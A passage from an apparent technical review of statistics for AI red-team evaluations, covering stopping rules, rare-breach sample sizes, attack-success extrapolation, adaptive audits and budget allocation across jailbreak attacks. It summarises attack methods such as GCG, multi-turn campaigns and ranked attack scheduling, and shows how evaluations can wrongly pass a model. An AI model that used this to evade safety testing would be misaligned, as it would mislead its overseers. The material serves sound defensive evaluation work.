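Red-team evaluators should expect a smaller benefit, because stopping early saves only labels and the target model still has to run on the whole pool. *CELEUS* also treats the pool as a sample from a wider population and widens the interval to account for sampling. For pools below about 3,500 items, this allowance alone exceeds 5 points, so even labelling every item would not reach the target precision. An evaluator who wants the breach rate only for the pool can leave the allowance out.

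*CELEUS* also reports a single best estimate, which is unbiased if the number of labels is fixed in advance. The paper warns that the estimate may be biased when the results determine when to stop, so the interval is safer to rely on.

### Bayesian precision rules

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible breach rates, and updates it after each result to get the posterior. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability. A precision rule stops the run when this interval is narrower than a chosen width.

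The posterior depends on the prior and the results but not on the reason for stopping, so repeated checks don't change what the credible interval means. That meaning still depends on the prior and the statistical model being right. Unlike a confidence sequence, a 97% credible interval isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate as often as its stated percentage over many evaluations.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies this approach in optstop, a free software package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Pilditch measured the difference between the two guarantees in a simulation with a fixed number of trials. For true averages between 10% and 90%, nominal 94% credible intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. When the true rate was exactly zero, the intervals never contained it, because the model keeps every item's rate at 0.25% or above. The error in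 that case was less than one percentage point on average.

### How optstop decides to stop

optstop works at two levels. An item is one test question, which corresponds to an attack, and a grouping is usually one model on one task, which corresponds to a target and its attack suite. Each level has its own width threshold.

At the item level, optstop calculates a credible interval for each item's success rate from its repetitions. This interval rarely becomes narrow enough to stop testing an item in a short run. By the paper's formulas, an attack with no breaches in ten trials still has an interval about 25 percentage points wide. Getting below 5 points takes nearly 60 trials with no breaches, even without the low-rate safeguard described below.

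The grouping level pools evidence across items. For yes-or-no results, the model gives item i its own success rate θᵢ, where

ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ

Here μ sets the typical item's rate, σ sets how much items differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable for each item. The model estimates all of these together, so an item's estimated rate is pulled towards the others when it has few trials and stays close to its observed rate when it has many. Optstop periodically recalculates the credible interval for the average of the θᵢ and ends the whole grouping if the interval is narrower than a threshold, which is 5 points (±2.5) by default.

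If the interval stays too wide, optstop can also stop when the width stabilises. It fits a straight line to the recent interval widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper. More trials would still help at that point, because an interval normally narrows with the square root of the number of trials, so the slope flattens while the interval is still narrowing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* is therefore too strong in describing this as the point where more data would add nothing. In Pilditch's test of this rule, with loosened settings, the runs stopped after 19% to 25% of their trials whether the width target was 5 points or half a point. An evaluator who uses this rule should publish the width reached.

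optstop takes extra care when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the threshold, and it requires a slope five times flatter. With the default settings, the interval must then be narrower than 1 point. This applies only to low rates, so a red-team evaluator has to record a breach as a success. If a refusal counts as the success, a robust target scores near 100% and the safeguard never switches on.

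Pilditch tested the safeguard on synthetic data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without it, the run stopped at trial 120 with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, the run continued to trial 910 and the estimate was 0.8%. But in this test the safeguard was set to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. If optstop uses the same estimate to trigger the safeguard, the default setting would have let the run stop at trial 120, when the estimate was still above 1%. An evaluator measuring rare breaches should set the trigger well above the rate that matters.

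### The nine validation settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had 2,000 planned trials (200 items with ten repetitions each), except one with 1,980. All the trials ran to the end, while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full run's by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

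The three settings with yes-or-no scores are the closest to red teaming. They used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and savings ranged from 59% to 84%. The other six settings used a writing benchmark with graded scores, which carry more information per trial. None of the nine measured attacks or refusals, and none had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard.

The yes-or-no setting with the lowest success rate, about 5%, was GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems. Optstop would have stopped it at trial 318, after one or two attempts at each problem. That is enough to estimate the average over the suite, but almost useless for estimating any single attack's breach rate. The two scores differed by about 0.006, which is small on the full scale but roughly an eighth of a 5% rate. A threshold of ±2.5 percentage points is half of such a rate, so an evaluator who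 expects few breaches needs a narrower threshold.

Pilditch also tested whether stopping early changed the results by more than 0.02, or by more than 0.1 on the writing benchmark's scale of 0 to 10. Six settings showed no difference that large, and three were undecided, including the 5% setting. Pooling all nine settings gave an average effect of 0.0003 and resolved the undecided cases. But this analysis assumed that the settings resemble each other, and most of its evidence that stopping early had little effect on the mathematics result came from writing scores.

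The percentage savings also depend on the large number of trials originally planned. By the usual normal approximation, a fixed-n run needs about 360 independent trials to estimate a 5% rate to within ±2.5 points with 97% confidence. optstop used 318, which is close to that, so most of its 84% saving came from planning 2,000 trials, far more than this precision required. If the plan had used two repetitions per item, stopping at trial 318 would have saved about 20%. In a smaller test with 100 items and five repetitions, optstop saved 46% and 52% on two yes-or-no benchmarks. AISI also says that savings may be smaller for leaner designs.

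optstop adds a way to find the right number of trials without knowing the success rate in advance. This works only if the items come in random order. AISI's evaluation software can shuffle them but doesn't by default. In one writing setting, optstop would have stopped after 54 of the 200 items. If a red-team suite listed its attacks by type, a run that stopped that early could miss entire types.

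### Choosing a rule

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on cheaper evaluation in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and note that the savings from sequential methods depend on how hard the question is. The savings also depend on the baseline and on what the method saves, so the percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the methods.

| Rule | Question answered | Guarantee | Typical saving |
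|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | Does the evidence favour the acceptable or the unacceptable breach rate? | Limits on both error rates at the two chosen rates | 39% to 55% of trials at those rates in the 5% and 20% example, about 12% between them |
| Planned checks (Arviv and colleagues) | What is the average score, to a set precision? | Approximate coverage over a preset number of checks | 80% of examples at ±2.5 points |
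| Confidence sequence | What is the breach rate, whenever the run stops? | All intervals contain the true rate with 95% probability | Depends on the precision required; needs more trials than a fixed-n interval of the same width |
| *CELEUS* | What is the average rate over a large pool? | The same as a confidence sequence | 54% to 62% of labels compared with a standard e-process, but no target runs |
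| optstop | Is the suite's average known precisely enough? | A narrow credible interval if the width rule ends the run; coverage depends on the model | 57% to 97% of about 2,000 trials; 46% to 52% on yes-or-no scores in a leaner design |

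## Rare breaches and trials that are not independent

The examples so far have mostly used breach rates of 5% and 20%. For a serious harm, an evaluator may need to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1%. Early stopping then saves much less on attacks that pass, because it takes hundreds of clean trials to show that a breach is rare.

### Sample sizes for rare breaches

Suppose p0 is 0.1%, p1 is 1%, and both error limits are 5%. (These numbers are again calculated, not measured.) A clean trial is almost equally likely at both rates, so it lowers the SPRT's score by only 0.009. The test needs 326 clean trials in a row to pass an attack. A breach adds 2.30 to the score, which cancels about 254 clean trials, and a second breach within the first 185 trials fails the attack. By Wald's approximation, the test averages about 393 trials at the acceptable rate and 188 at the unacceptable one.

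A fixed-n plan needs only 299 trials if it passes an attack on zero breaches and fails it otherwise. An attack with a 1% breach rate has a 4.95% chance of producing no breach in 299 trials, so the plan stays just within the limit on missed breaches. On an attack that never succeeds, the SPRT takes 27 more trials than this plan. But the plan also fails about 26% of attacks whose true breach rate is 0.1%. To keep both errors within 5%, a fixed-n plan needs 628 trials and must allow up to two breaches. At the acceptable rate, the SPRT uses about 37% fewer trials than that larger plan.

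Both tests are far too long for an ordinary red-team run. With a cap of 50 trials, this SPRT cannot pass any attack, and an attack with a 1% breach rate fails only 9% of the time and is inconclusive the other 91%. Passing 200 attacks would take at least 65,200 trials, compared with 10,000 in the fixed-n run described earlier. Distinguishing a 0.01% breach rate from 0.1% would take 3,270 clean trials per attack.

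Early stopping still saves many trials on attacks that often succeed. An attack that works half the time fails this test after about four trials. But a robust target will resist most attacks, and the attacks it resists need the long runs.

### The rule of three

Setting the chance of no breach in n independent trials, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest breach rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

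p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical studies in 1983. The 95% upper limit on the breach rate is about 6% after 50 trials without a breach and about 1% after 300.

This limit holds even if the evaluator doesn't set the number of trials in advance, as long as it is applied only to runs with no breaches. The limit falls below the true rate only after about 3/p clean trials from the start, and the chance of that is 5% however often the evaluator checks. Showing that a breach rate is below 5% takes 59 clean trials. The averaged likelihood ratio in the previous section needs 158 because its interval stays valid after a breach. The evaluator has to choose between the two methods before the run, since switching after a breach adds another chance of error.

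### The evidential ceiling

Bandana Kaur uses the same arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate how much a clean result can prove. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result, within a fixed testing budget, can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. Evidence for safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. The strongest evidence for safety that a fixed set of prompts can give is a run with no breaches, which multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

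[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

This is also the SPRT's likelihood ratio after n clean trials. An evaluator needs about −ln τ / (p1 − p0) clean trials to reduce the odds to τ times their earlier value.

The ceiling depends heavily on how rare the harm is. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on all 520 prompts reduces the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. At 0.1%, the factor is 1.3, and at 0.01%, the odds fall by less than 3%. Even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should rely on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

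How far the odds must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single breach. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the abstract, Kaur says that a clean result outweighs a failure, which is misleading because both results here favour the acceptable rate. The expected number of breaches is 5.2 at the elevated rate and 2.6 at the acceptable rate of 0.5%, so a single breach also suggests lower risk. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. A single breach counts against the model and is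 still outweighed by a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Whatever the rates, one confirmed breach proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

### Variation between attacks

All these calculations assume a single breach rate. A suite contains many attacks, and the same average can come from very different sets of rates. Each of these three suites has an average breach rate of 1%:

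| Suite | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | Attacks that breach in all of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack breaches 1% of the time | 9.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| One attack in 10 breaches 10% of the time, the rest never | 6.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| One attack in 100 always breaches, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last column uses a measure from *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) that counts an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds. Unlike ASR@N, it separates reliable attacks from those that succeed occasionally.

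Variation between attacks can make a stopping rule unreliable if it pools trials from the whole suite. Suppose an evaluator uses the SPRT to distinguish breach rates of 0.1% and 1% on a large suite, taking the attacks in random order and running 50 trials of each before starting the next. If one attack in 100 always breaches and the rest never do, there is a 93% chance that none of the first seven attacks breaches. The test then passes the suite at trial 326, partway through the seventh attack, although it should pass a suite with a 1% average breach rate only about 5% of the time.

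Running each attack once before repeating any avoids this problem if the order is random and the suite has enough attacks. But a passing result then applies only to the average breach rate across the suite, which can be 0.1% even if one attack in 1,000 always works.

Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Kaur applies this to prompts written from a common template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. If none of them causes a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is then roughly 2% instead of 0.57%, though Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate. The same formula applies to repeated trials of one attack. If every attack either always or never breaches, the correlation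 is 1, and 50 trials of an attack give no more information than one.

A report therefore has to state what it is counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful results among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful response. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the share of responses that were harmful.

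### Predicting success over many attempts

Feng and colleagues use the variation between attacks to predict the success rate for a large number of attempts from a small number of trials. Their method, SABER, assumes that the breach rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, here called a and b. SABER chooses the a and b that make the observed breach counts most probable. For large N, the model then gives

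ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a sets how quickly the remaining attacks succeed as attempts increase. If a is 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% as many attacks without a breach.

The version of SABER that Feng and colleagues mainly use starts from the observed ASR@n and needs only a:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a

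For example, if 60% of attacks breach within 100 trials and a is 0.4, the predicted ASR@1000 is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with three attack methods, two targets and two judges. From 100 trials per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline puts each request's observed breach rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it treats a request with no breaches in 100 trials as impossible to breach and usually predicts too low a rate. SABER's predictions were also too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

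Early stopping makes these predictions harder because attacks get different numbers of trials. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of trials per request at random, the errors grew. The formula with both a and b can use uneven counts and did better than the other version for smaller N, such as predicting ASR@200 from an average of 50 trials. But Feng and colleagues didn't test stopping rules that depend on the results. An SPRT that passes attacks after 18 clean trials would leave little information about the lowest breach rates, which largely determine ASR@1000. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a Python package, so evaluators can check its predictions against their own complete runs.

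The method assumes a Beta distribution, under which ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows, so the prediction will eventually be too high if some attacks can never succeed. A single Beta distribution can also fit badly when the breach rates have two peaks, such as at 0 and 50%, because a Beta curve can have two peaks only at 0 and 100%. Evaluators should plot the observed rates before trusting an extrapolation to ten times as many attempts.

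### Repeated responses and attackers that learn

SABER, like the SPRT, assumes that the trials of an attack are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report that their own software violated this assumption. It sent the same prompt 100 times to a target at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 responses were one attempt repeated. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of trials. In their corrected experiments, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a filter may return the same refusal every time it blocks a prompt.

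When an attacker learns from earlier replies, its chance of success changes during the run, so the attack has no fixed breach rate. Suppose an attacker model fails 60 times and then finds an approach that works half the time. The SPRT for rates of 5% and 20% would have stopped at trial 18 and recorded a pass.

If the attacker learns from earlier trials, a pass becomes less reliable, more so than a fail. The limit on false alarms still holds if every trial has at most a p0 chance of a breach, whatever happened before it, because the likelihood ratio then can't grow on average. The limit on missed breaches requires at least a p1 chance on every trial, including the first, and an attacker that is still learning may start below p1.

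One remedy is to count a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial has to start with a different operator or random seed and no memory of the first. The SPRT then works as before, but 18 clean campaigns of 20 prompts each take 360 target calls. The campaigns also need the same stopping rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that stopping on the judge's verdict can change which responses a method generates.

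A good campaign can be worth the resources it takes. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 trials without a breach if the breach rate per trial were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a reference model known to have the harmful capability. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate.

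### What an adaptive audit can guarantee

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for auditors who choose each case after seeing the earlier results. It tests whether the system has a failure mode, meaning a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which average performance is below a threshold. In red teaming, this could be a type of attack that makes up at least 5% of the suite and has an average breach rate above 5%. The test doesn't estimate the system's overall average performance, because an auditor who looks for weak spots will find more failures than a random sample would.

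The procedure tests two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. The "auditor's null" is that, by the end of a budget of m cases, the auditor will have found a failure mode and will keep choosing failing groups from then on.

At each step the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and scores the response. The simplest test of the model's null, that no failure mode exists, uses the SPRT's likelihood ratio, for example with a 5% threshold and a 20% alternative. The auditor rejects the null when the ratio reaches 20. The ratio is an e-process, so if the null is true it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor chooses groups or decides when to stop.

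Zhou and colleagues improve this basic test in two ways. They replace the fixed alternative of 20% with an estimate that the auditor updates after each case, and they divide the initial stake among many possible starting points so that a long unsuccessful search doesn't use it all up. In the example of 60 clean trials followed by an approach that works half the time, the basic total takes about 22 more trials to reach 20. Dividing the stake equally among 100 starting points reduces this to about 13.

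Early stopping can't shorten a successful audit in the same way. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the auditor's null is false, no anytime-valid test can reject it before case m with probability above the test's permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find the failure mode on the next case. A second running total therefore starts at case m and grows when the chosen groups perform well. The audit ends when either total reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the chance of rejecting a true one is at most 5% for the two tests together.

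Passing the audit shows only that this auditor did not keep finding failing groups. It is evidence of the whole system's robustness only if m is large enough and the auditor's method would eventually find any failure mode.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the procedure on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated weaknesses in chemistry. Among the auditors that had to learn where the weakness was, the version with both improvements detected it most often. Auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed flawed systems. When there was no weakness, none of the methods detected one. The abstract's figure of "as few as 20 observations" to reach a conclusion matches the 15 to 25 cases that an auditor needed when it was given the weakness's location in advance.

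The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version with both improvements again did best among the adaptive methods.

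Neither experiment involved an attacker trying to breach a model's safeguards. The guarantee requires the auditor to draw cases at random from the chosen group. An attacker who picks the single most effective prompt in a group can make the test report a failure mode even when the group's average breach rate is acceptable. If the auditor instead tests the hypothesis that every possible prompt has an acceptable breach rate, the attacker may choose prompts freely, and the limit on false alarms still holds. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least one prompt has an unacceptable rate, but not how common such prompts are.

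## Sharing one budget across many attacks

The SPRT determines when to stop testing each attack separately, but evaluators usually have a single limit for the whole suite, such as 10,000 target calls or $2,500. They can use trials saved on settled attacks to test unsettled ones, so early stopping may produce better evidence within the same limit instead of a smaller bill.

As a calculated illustration, suppose that 160 of a suite's 200 attacks never succeed and the other 40 succeed half the time. A fixed-n run with 50 trials per attack uses 10,000 trials, which is just enough to distinguish a 5% breach rate from 20%. The SPRT for the same two rates uses about 3,100. The evaluator can use the saved trials to make the test stricter. Lowering the unacceptable rate from 20% to 10% raises the total to about 9,200 trials, still fewer than the fixed-n run. But the budget then has room for only about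 seven borderline attacks, because each attack with a true breach rate of 5% takes about 100 more trials than one that never succeeds.

In this example, a stopping rule leaves part of the budget unused, and the evaluator decides how to use it. An allocation rule automates that decision: it determines which attack gets the next trial or how far to run it.

### Running only some attacks to the end

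Following every multi-turn attack until it succeeds can be very expensive. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) treats a similar problem with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Here the event is an AI agent completing a task, and the survival time is the number of interactions it needs. An evaluator who stops a run after 20 interactions without success knows only that the survival time is more than 20. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

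Feldman and Romano had earlier used the same framing in DAPRO, a method for allocating a budget across multi-turn jailbreaks. In DAPRO, the survival time is the number of turns until the first breach.

The newer method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the survival time before each run. With a 90% target, the true time should exceed the bound in at most 10% of runs. To check this, the evaluator has to run some tasks as far as their bounds. The simplest allocation rule in the paper, applied to attacks, works like this:

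1. Predict a bound of u turns for the next attack.
2. Add a fixed allowance, say 25 turns, to whatever earlier attacks left unspent.
3. Divide the total by u to get the probability of running the attack, up to a maximum of 1.
4. Run the attack for up to u turns with that probability, and otherwise skip it.
5. Charge the budget u times the probability, whether or not the attack ran.
6. If the attack ran and did not succeed within u turns, count one miss divided by the probability, and raise future bounds.

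For example, if the first three attacks have bounds of 40, 10 and 80 turns, they run with probabilities of 0.625, 1 and 0.5. The third attack can use the 15 turns of the second attack's allowance that were left unused. A miss on the third attack counts as two, by the same kind of weighting that *CELEUS* applies to labels.

PROBE refines this approach by choosing the probabilities to reduce the expected gap between actual and promised coverage. It also fills in skipped runs with a model's estimate of the chance of a miss, and corrects the observed runs so that errors in those estimates cancel on average.

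The budget limit applies to expected spending, so actual spending can exceed it. In the example, there is a 31% chance that all three attacks run, which could take 130 turns against a budget of 75. An evaluator with a hard limit needs the alternative version in the paper's appendix. The coverage guarantee is also an average over all tasks, so the bounds may be poor for a particular type of task. The guarantee's allowance for chance is large when the probability of running a task can be small. With 1,000 tasks, a minimum probability of 10% and 95% confidence, the paper's formula puts this allowance at about 25 percentage points, although another term in the guarantee can offset it.

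PROBE did better in practice than this allowance suggests. On software engineering, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks, its coverage was closer to the target and its bounds were tighter than with the weighting alone. Lotan and colleagues say the framework can also measure the time to unsafe behaviour, but these experiments measured success on ordinary tasks.

An evaluator who knows all the prompts in advance can plan the allocation at the start. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), from the same research group, chooses the probabilities that minimise the sum of 1/πᵢ within the budget, where πᵢ is the probability of running prompt i to its planned length. Minimising this sum discourages small probabilities, which produce large weights and noisy estimates. Each probability is then inversely proportional to the square root of the budget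 its prompt would use, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that would use four times as much budget therefore gets half the chance of running.

### Choosing which attacks to try first

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) considers an evaluator who has 30 attack methods but can make only five attempts at each harmful request. The scheduler ranks the methods, and the evaluator tries them in order until one succeeds or the attempts run out. The paper compares four ways to rank them:

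- by their past success rates on 50 other requests;
- by asking a language model to combine those rates with descriptions of the request, the methods and the target;
- by Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible success rate for each method, sorts by the draws and updates the range of plausible rates after each request;
- by adjusting the language model's ranking according to earlier successes and failures.

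Ranking methods by past success rates alone was almost enough for two of the three targets. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the top-ranked method succeeded on 92% of requests, and 99% of requests succeeded within five attempts. On GPT-5.2, which was harder, the same ranking succeeded on 36% of requests at the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five. With the language model's help, these rates rose to 39%, 74% and 79%. The test set has 100 requests, so the gains are two to five requests, and they require extra model calls.

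The language model helped more when GPT-5.2 had a defence that changed which attacks worked. With Backtranslation, which tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt, first-attempt success rose by 19 points, but success within five attempts rose by only 5. The paper also found that feedback from earlier requests was particularly useful when a defence made the past rates outdated.

In the fourth method, feedback has little influence compared with the language model's ranking. Each place in the ranking is worth one point, while 50 failures without a success subtract ln 51, or about 3.9 points. An attack with that record therefore drops only about four places out of 30 relative to an untried one.

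### Spending more on serious failures

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) also consider how serious a failure would be. They used 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Each scenario has an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. Each failure adds its scenario's impact score to a total that the allocation rule tries to maximize.

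Their main rule is a form of Thompson sampling. It estimates each scenario's failure rate from the scenario's own results and from features such as whether it involves a payment. It then draws a plausible rate from that estimate and multiplies it by the impact score. The scenario with the highest product gets the next trial. A simpler rule multiplies the impact score by the observed failure rate, treats untried scenarios as certain to fail, and picks a scenario at random 10% of the time.

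The table shows each rule's score as a percentage of the best possible score for that number of trials, averaged over 30 replays of the recorded data.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Observed failure rate only | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Impact score × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
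| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, most of the improvement over uniform allocation comes from repeating scenarios that have already failed. Adding the impact score helps further, and Thompson sampling adds only four more points. The simple rule does slightly better than Thompson sampling at 100 trials. An evaluator with a small budget could start with the simple rule and lose little.

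The score also rewards finding the same failure repeatedly. A scenario with an impact score of 5 that fails in 12 trials adds 60 points, almost as much as uniform allocation's average total of 62.2 from 50 trials. A red team that wants to find different weaknesses should give credit only for an attack's first breach, or give less credit for repeats. These experiments measured customer service errors rather than breaches, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to red teaming.

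### Why finding breaches distorts the breach rate

A rule designed to find breaches concentrates trials on the attacks that succeed most often, so the raw average overstates the suite's breach rate. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed half the time and the other 180 succeed 1% of the time. The suite's breach rate is 5.9%, but if the evaluator gives half of all trials to the 20 strong attacks, about 25.5% of trials will be breaches.

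Averaging each attack's observed breach rate with equal weight fixes this if the evaluator chose the number of trials for each attack in advance. If the number depends on the results, those rates can be biased, as they are after an SPRT. For example, suppose the evaluator runs each attack once and gives nine more trials only to those that breach. An attack with a 50% breach rate then has an average observed rate of 27.5%, because half the time it gets only one trial and its observed rate is 0%.

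Random selection with PROBE's weighting can correct for this, but only if every attack has some chance of being selected. Always picking the highest-scoring attack gives the others no chance, and reweighting cannot recover the missing measurements. Scheduling a fixed library adds another bias, because lower-ranked methods are tried only on the requests where higher-ranked ones failed.

A simpler solution is to divide the budget. In the example above, the evaluator could give each attack 10 trials, use only those 2,000 trials to estimate the suite's breach rate, and use the other 8,000 to look for breaches. The standard error of the estimate would be 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.18 if all 10,000 trials were spread equally.

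If the only goal is to estimate the suite's rate, the best allocation gives each attack trials in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its breach rate. Each strong attack then gets about 180 trials and each weak one about 36, which reduces the standard error from 0.18 to 0.14 points. This rule also favours the strong attacks here, but it gives few trials to an attack that always succeeds, because more trials would add little information. A rule that counts breaches would keep repeating that attack.

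*LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* uses uncertainty to divide a judging budget, requesting more scores for the responses whose scores vary most. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, it reports a smaller worst-case error than with uniform allocation.

### False alarms across the whole suite

The SPRT limits the chance of a false alarm for each attack separately. If all 200 attacks in a suite are acceptable and the limit is 5%, the evaluator can expect up to 10 false alarms. If 190 are acceptable and 10 are not, as many as half of the attacks the test flags as unacceptable could be false alarms.

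The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests. With 200 attacks, the limit for each becomes 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm in the suite is then about 5%, whether or not the attacks' results are correlated. In the SPRT for rates of 5% and 20%, the correction raises the upper boundary from 2.94 to 8.24. The averages below use Wald's approximation.

| | 5% limit per attack | 5% limit for the suite |
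|---|---|---|
| Clean trials in a row to pass | 18 | 18 |
| Breaches in a row to fail | 3 | 6 |
| Average trials at a 5% breach rate | 28 | 32 |
| Average trials at a 20% breach rate | 19 | 55 |

The correction adds no trials for attacks that never succeed, and only a few for those that almost always do. It adds many for attacks with a breach rate near 20%, and a cap of 50 trials is now too low for them. An attack now needs 11 breaches to fail at trial 50, while a 20% breach rate produces 10 on average. The evaluator can use the trials saved on other attacks to raise the cap.

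Missed breaches accumulate in the same way. If 40 attacks are unacceptable and the limit is 5% for each, the test may pass two of them on average. Dividing the missed-breach limit by 200 would raise the number of clean trials needed for a pass from 18 to 48. Of the two corrections, this one adds more trials when the target is robust, because most attacks pass.

### Calls, computation or money

Two attacks can have the same budget in one unit and very different budgets in another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) contrasts an attack that optimises a prompt over 500 steps with one that rewrites it once. Their success rates alone don't show this difference.

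*Fair ASR* (2026) gives different attacks the same number of target calls. Calls are easy to count, even when the target is a closed model. When *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited every multi-turn attack to 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts, some attacks lost much more of their success than others. A limit on target calls leaves out the work of the attacker and the judge, and counts a short reply the same as a long one.

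In *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs. The researchers add up the FLOPs used by the target, the attacker and the judge, and plot the success rate against the total.

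A step of a simple template attack takes about 36 trillion FLOPs when the target and judge models have 8 billion parameters each and text lengths are typical of the experiments. The judge accounts for 32 trillion of these, because it reads about 2,000 tokens while the target writes about 250. A step of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to test many small changes to a prompt, takes about 246 trillion. Giving both attacks the same number of steps would therefore give GCG nearly seven times as much computation.

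FLOPs can be used to compare attacks run on different hardware, but outsiders often can't calculate them for closed models because the developers may not publish the number of parameters. The FLOP total also includes the computation used by a judge, which a real attacker might not need. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that FLOPs can be converted to dollars with a factor for the hardware or contract, but the price of a commercial model doesn't necessarily reflect its computing cost.

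Money is the natural unit for an evaluator's budget because it combines all the costs of a run. But a price cut or a discount for cached text can make an attack look cheaper even though it requires the same effort. Counting trials instead can understate savings. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's 50-trial comparison, Thompson sampling found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure per trial as uniform allocation, but five times as much per dollar, because the trials it chose were cheaper. An evaluator who sets the budget in dollars should also record the number of target calls and the tokens used by each model, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

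## How a confidence-gated judge cascade works

A judge cascade lowers the cost of judging trials, whereas early stopping and budget allocation change how many trials each attack gets. A cheap judge evaluates each response first, and a rule called the confidence gate determines whether its verdict stands or the response goes to a strong judge.

### One response through the cascade

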